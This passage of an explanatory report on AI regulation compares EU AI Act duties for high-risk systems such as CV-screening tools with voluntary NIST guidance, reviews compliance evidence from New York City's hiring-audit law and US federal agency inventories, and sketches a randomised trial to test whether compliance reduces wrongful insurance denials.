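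The insurer's claims assistant would probably not count as high-risk. In insurance, the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not answering questions about burst pipes. The main duty for the assistant would be to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system. But if the insurer also bought a program to rank applicants for claims-handling jobs, that program would be high-risk. The table compares the duties for such a program with the voluntary American guidance.

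| Matter | Voluntary US guidance | AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Organisations choose among NIST's outcomes | The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life |
| Suppliers | Policies, inventories and contingency plans | The provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access it needs |
| Changes | Change management and repeated testing | A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment |
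| Monitoring | Monitoring in proportion to the risk | The provider must collect and analyse data on performance. The deployer must keep logs for at least six months |
| Serious incidents | Agencies encourage reports | The provider must report them, normally within 15 days |
| Breaches | No penalty | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

In a conformity assessment, the provider shows before sale that its system meets the Act's requirements. Punzi and colleagues list the requirements as risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their example is a program that reads applicants' CVs, turns them into numbers, compares them with the job description and produces a shortlist. A person then makes the final choice from the shortlist. A rented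 language model may do several of the program's steps, so a gap in the model developer's documentation can affect the evidence for all the steps it does.

A vendor that rents the model is still responsible for the finished program. If the model's developer sold its own recruitment program, it would have duties for both the model and the program. Punzi and colleagues also point out that even an open model can be too opaque for a vendor to explain why it ranked one applicant above another. The deployer then struggles to oversee the program, and may be unable to give a rejected applicant the explanation the Act entitles her to.

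The duty on substantial modifications is similarly hard to apply when a supplier makes the change. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Suppose the developer updates its model and the vendor's program starts ranking older applicants lower. The vendor may need a new assessment for a change it did not make and has not noticed. The vendor can reduce this problem by renting a fixed version of the model.

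If the program discriminated unlawfully, that could also be a serious incident, because the definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, but only ten days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines help once somebody has found a problem. A provider that never compares the rankings of older and younger applicants could remain unaware of discrimination for years, although it would be neglecting its duty to monitor the system.

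Binding law does not specify how much risk is acceptable either. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and requires the provider to judge the residual risks acceptable, but it gives no numbers. Two vendors whose programs wrongly reject 2% and 8% of good applicants could both argue that they comply. Under the Act, unlike NIST's framework, an authority can demand the evidence, disagree with the vendor's judgement and impose a penalty.

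Duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the original Act, most duties on high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's current consolidated text is therefore a better basis for a company's planning than the 2024 version.

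### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks to society, and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that explains how to meet these requirements, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

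Punzi and colleagues note that the code is not binding. A developer can sign it to help show that it meets the Act's duties, or decline and show this in another way. The code therefore falls between NIST's framework and the Act, since signing is voluntary but developers must meet the Act's duties either way.

The transparency chapter directly affects the insurer's supply chain. Developers that sign it agree to answer requests from companies building on their models, normally within 14 days, if those companies need the information to understand the model or to comply with the Act. This gives a small vendor a right to ask that it could not have negotiated alone. The answer might describe the model's purpose and how the developer tested it, but it would not include how often the model misreads flood exclusions, because the developer has probably never measured that.

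### Whether organisations comply

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the best sources of evidence because outsiders can check some of what it requires. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for audit reports and notices to applicants at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. The 18 reports would mean 23% compliance if 78 of the employers used such tools, and 100% if only 18 did. Nobody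 outside the companies can tell which figure is closer.

The audits that did appear mostly showed good results, with nearly all reporting impact ratios above 0.8, a rough threshold that American employment lawyers often use. An auditor calculates the ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often, so if a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them, or stopped using the tool, so the published ratios are a poor guide to hiring tools in general. The ratio also doesn't measure how well a tool identifies suitable applicants, and a tool that chose them at random would score close to 1.

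In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits the city's agencies, published a report on enforcement of the law. The city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The department also depended on complaints, but the city's telephone line misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. Applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, so a system that relies on complaints will miss most violations even if every call reaches the right office.

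These two studies suggest that a binding rule achieves little if companies decide whether it covers them and nobody checks. But the evidence comes from one city and one type of tool. The EU's rules give authorities wider powers and cover more of the supply chain, so they may produce a different result.

In December 2023 GAO reported that 20 of 23 US federal agencies had listed about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but only five of the 20 had given complete information on every use. An agency cannot test or monitor a system it has not listed properly. GAO audited inventories, though, and an agency with a poor inventory might still manage its most important systems well.

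The White House budget office set stricter requirements in April 2025. It gave agencies a year to document minimum practices for high-impact AI, meaning AI that is the main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment, impact assessment, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies are supposed to stop using a high-impact system that does not meet them, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

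The memorandum's deadline carries a consequence, which makes it stronger than a list of suggestions, but each agency decides which of its own systems are high-impact, just as employers in New York decide whether the hiring law applies to them. To find out whether the memorandum worked, a reviewer would have to examine the systems that agencies left out as well as the ones they reported. In its October 2026 audit of the Defense Department, GAO found that some of the staff it questioned did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems, which also shows the limits of relying on written policy.

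### Whether compliance reduces harm

None of these reviews measured whether harm to people decreased. The researchers counted published audits, potential violations and complete inventories, which are much easier to count than qualified applicants whom a program wrongly rejected.

A simple comparison of organisations that follow NIST's framework with those that don't could give the wrong answer. Suppose an insurer adopts the framework and reduces its wrongful denials from ten a month to six, and discovers three of the six because its monitoring has improved. A similar insurer that does not adopt it still makes ten but discovers only one. Judging by recorded cases, the framework would appear to have tripled wrongful denials, although it reduced them by 40%.

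There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because careful companies are more likely to adopt a framework and would probably have had fewer failures anyway. A survey that found fewer incidents among adopters would therefore not prove that adoption was the cause.

A regulator could avoid both problems with a trial. Suppose 40 insurers agreed to adopt the same practices, and the regulator randomly chose 20 to start first. Independent reviewers would read 1,000 denials of cover from each insurer every month for three months, so that every insurer's errors had the same chance of discovery. If each insurer makes 5,000 denials a month and ten are wrongful, the reviewers should find

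wrongful denials found in the group that waits = 20 insurers × 3 months × 1,000 × 10/5,000 = 120

If the practices halved wrongful denials, the reviewers would find about 60 in the other group. If the practices had no effect and the insurers were otherwise alike, chance would produce a difference of more than about 30 in only one of 20 trials, so a difference of 60 would be convincing. Real insurers would vary more than this, so the regulator might need to include more of them or measure their error rates beforehand.

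At six minutes an answer, the reviewers would need 12,000 hours, which would cost $600,000, or $15,000 per insurer. That is a modest price for finding out whether the practices prevent common errors, especially if a regulator is thinking of making the practices compulsory. The same trial could not test whether they prevent a rare failure costing $50 million. If each insurer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a failure each year, the 40 insurers together would average about one every 25 years.
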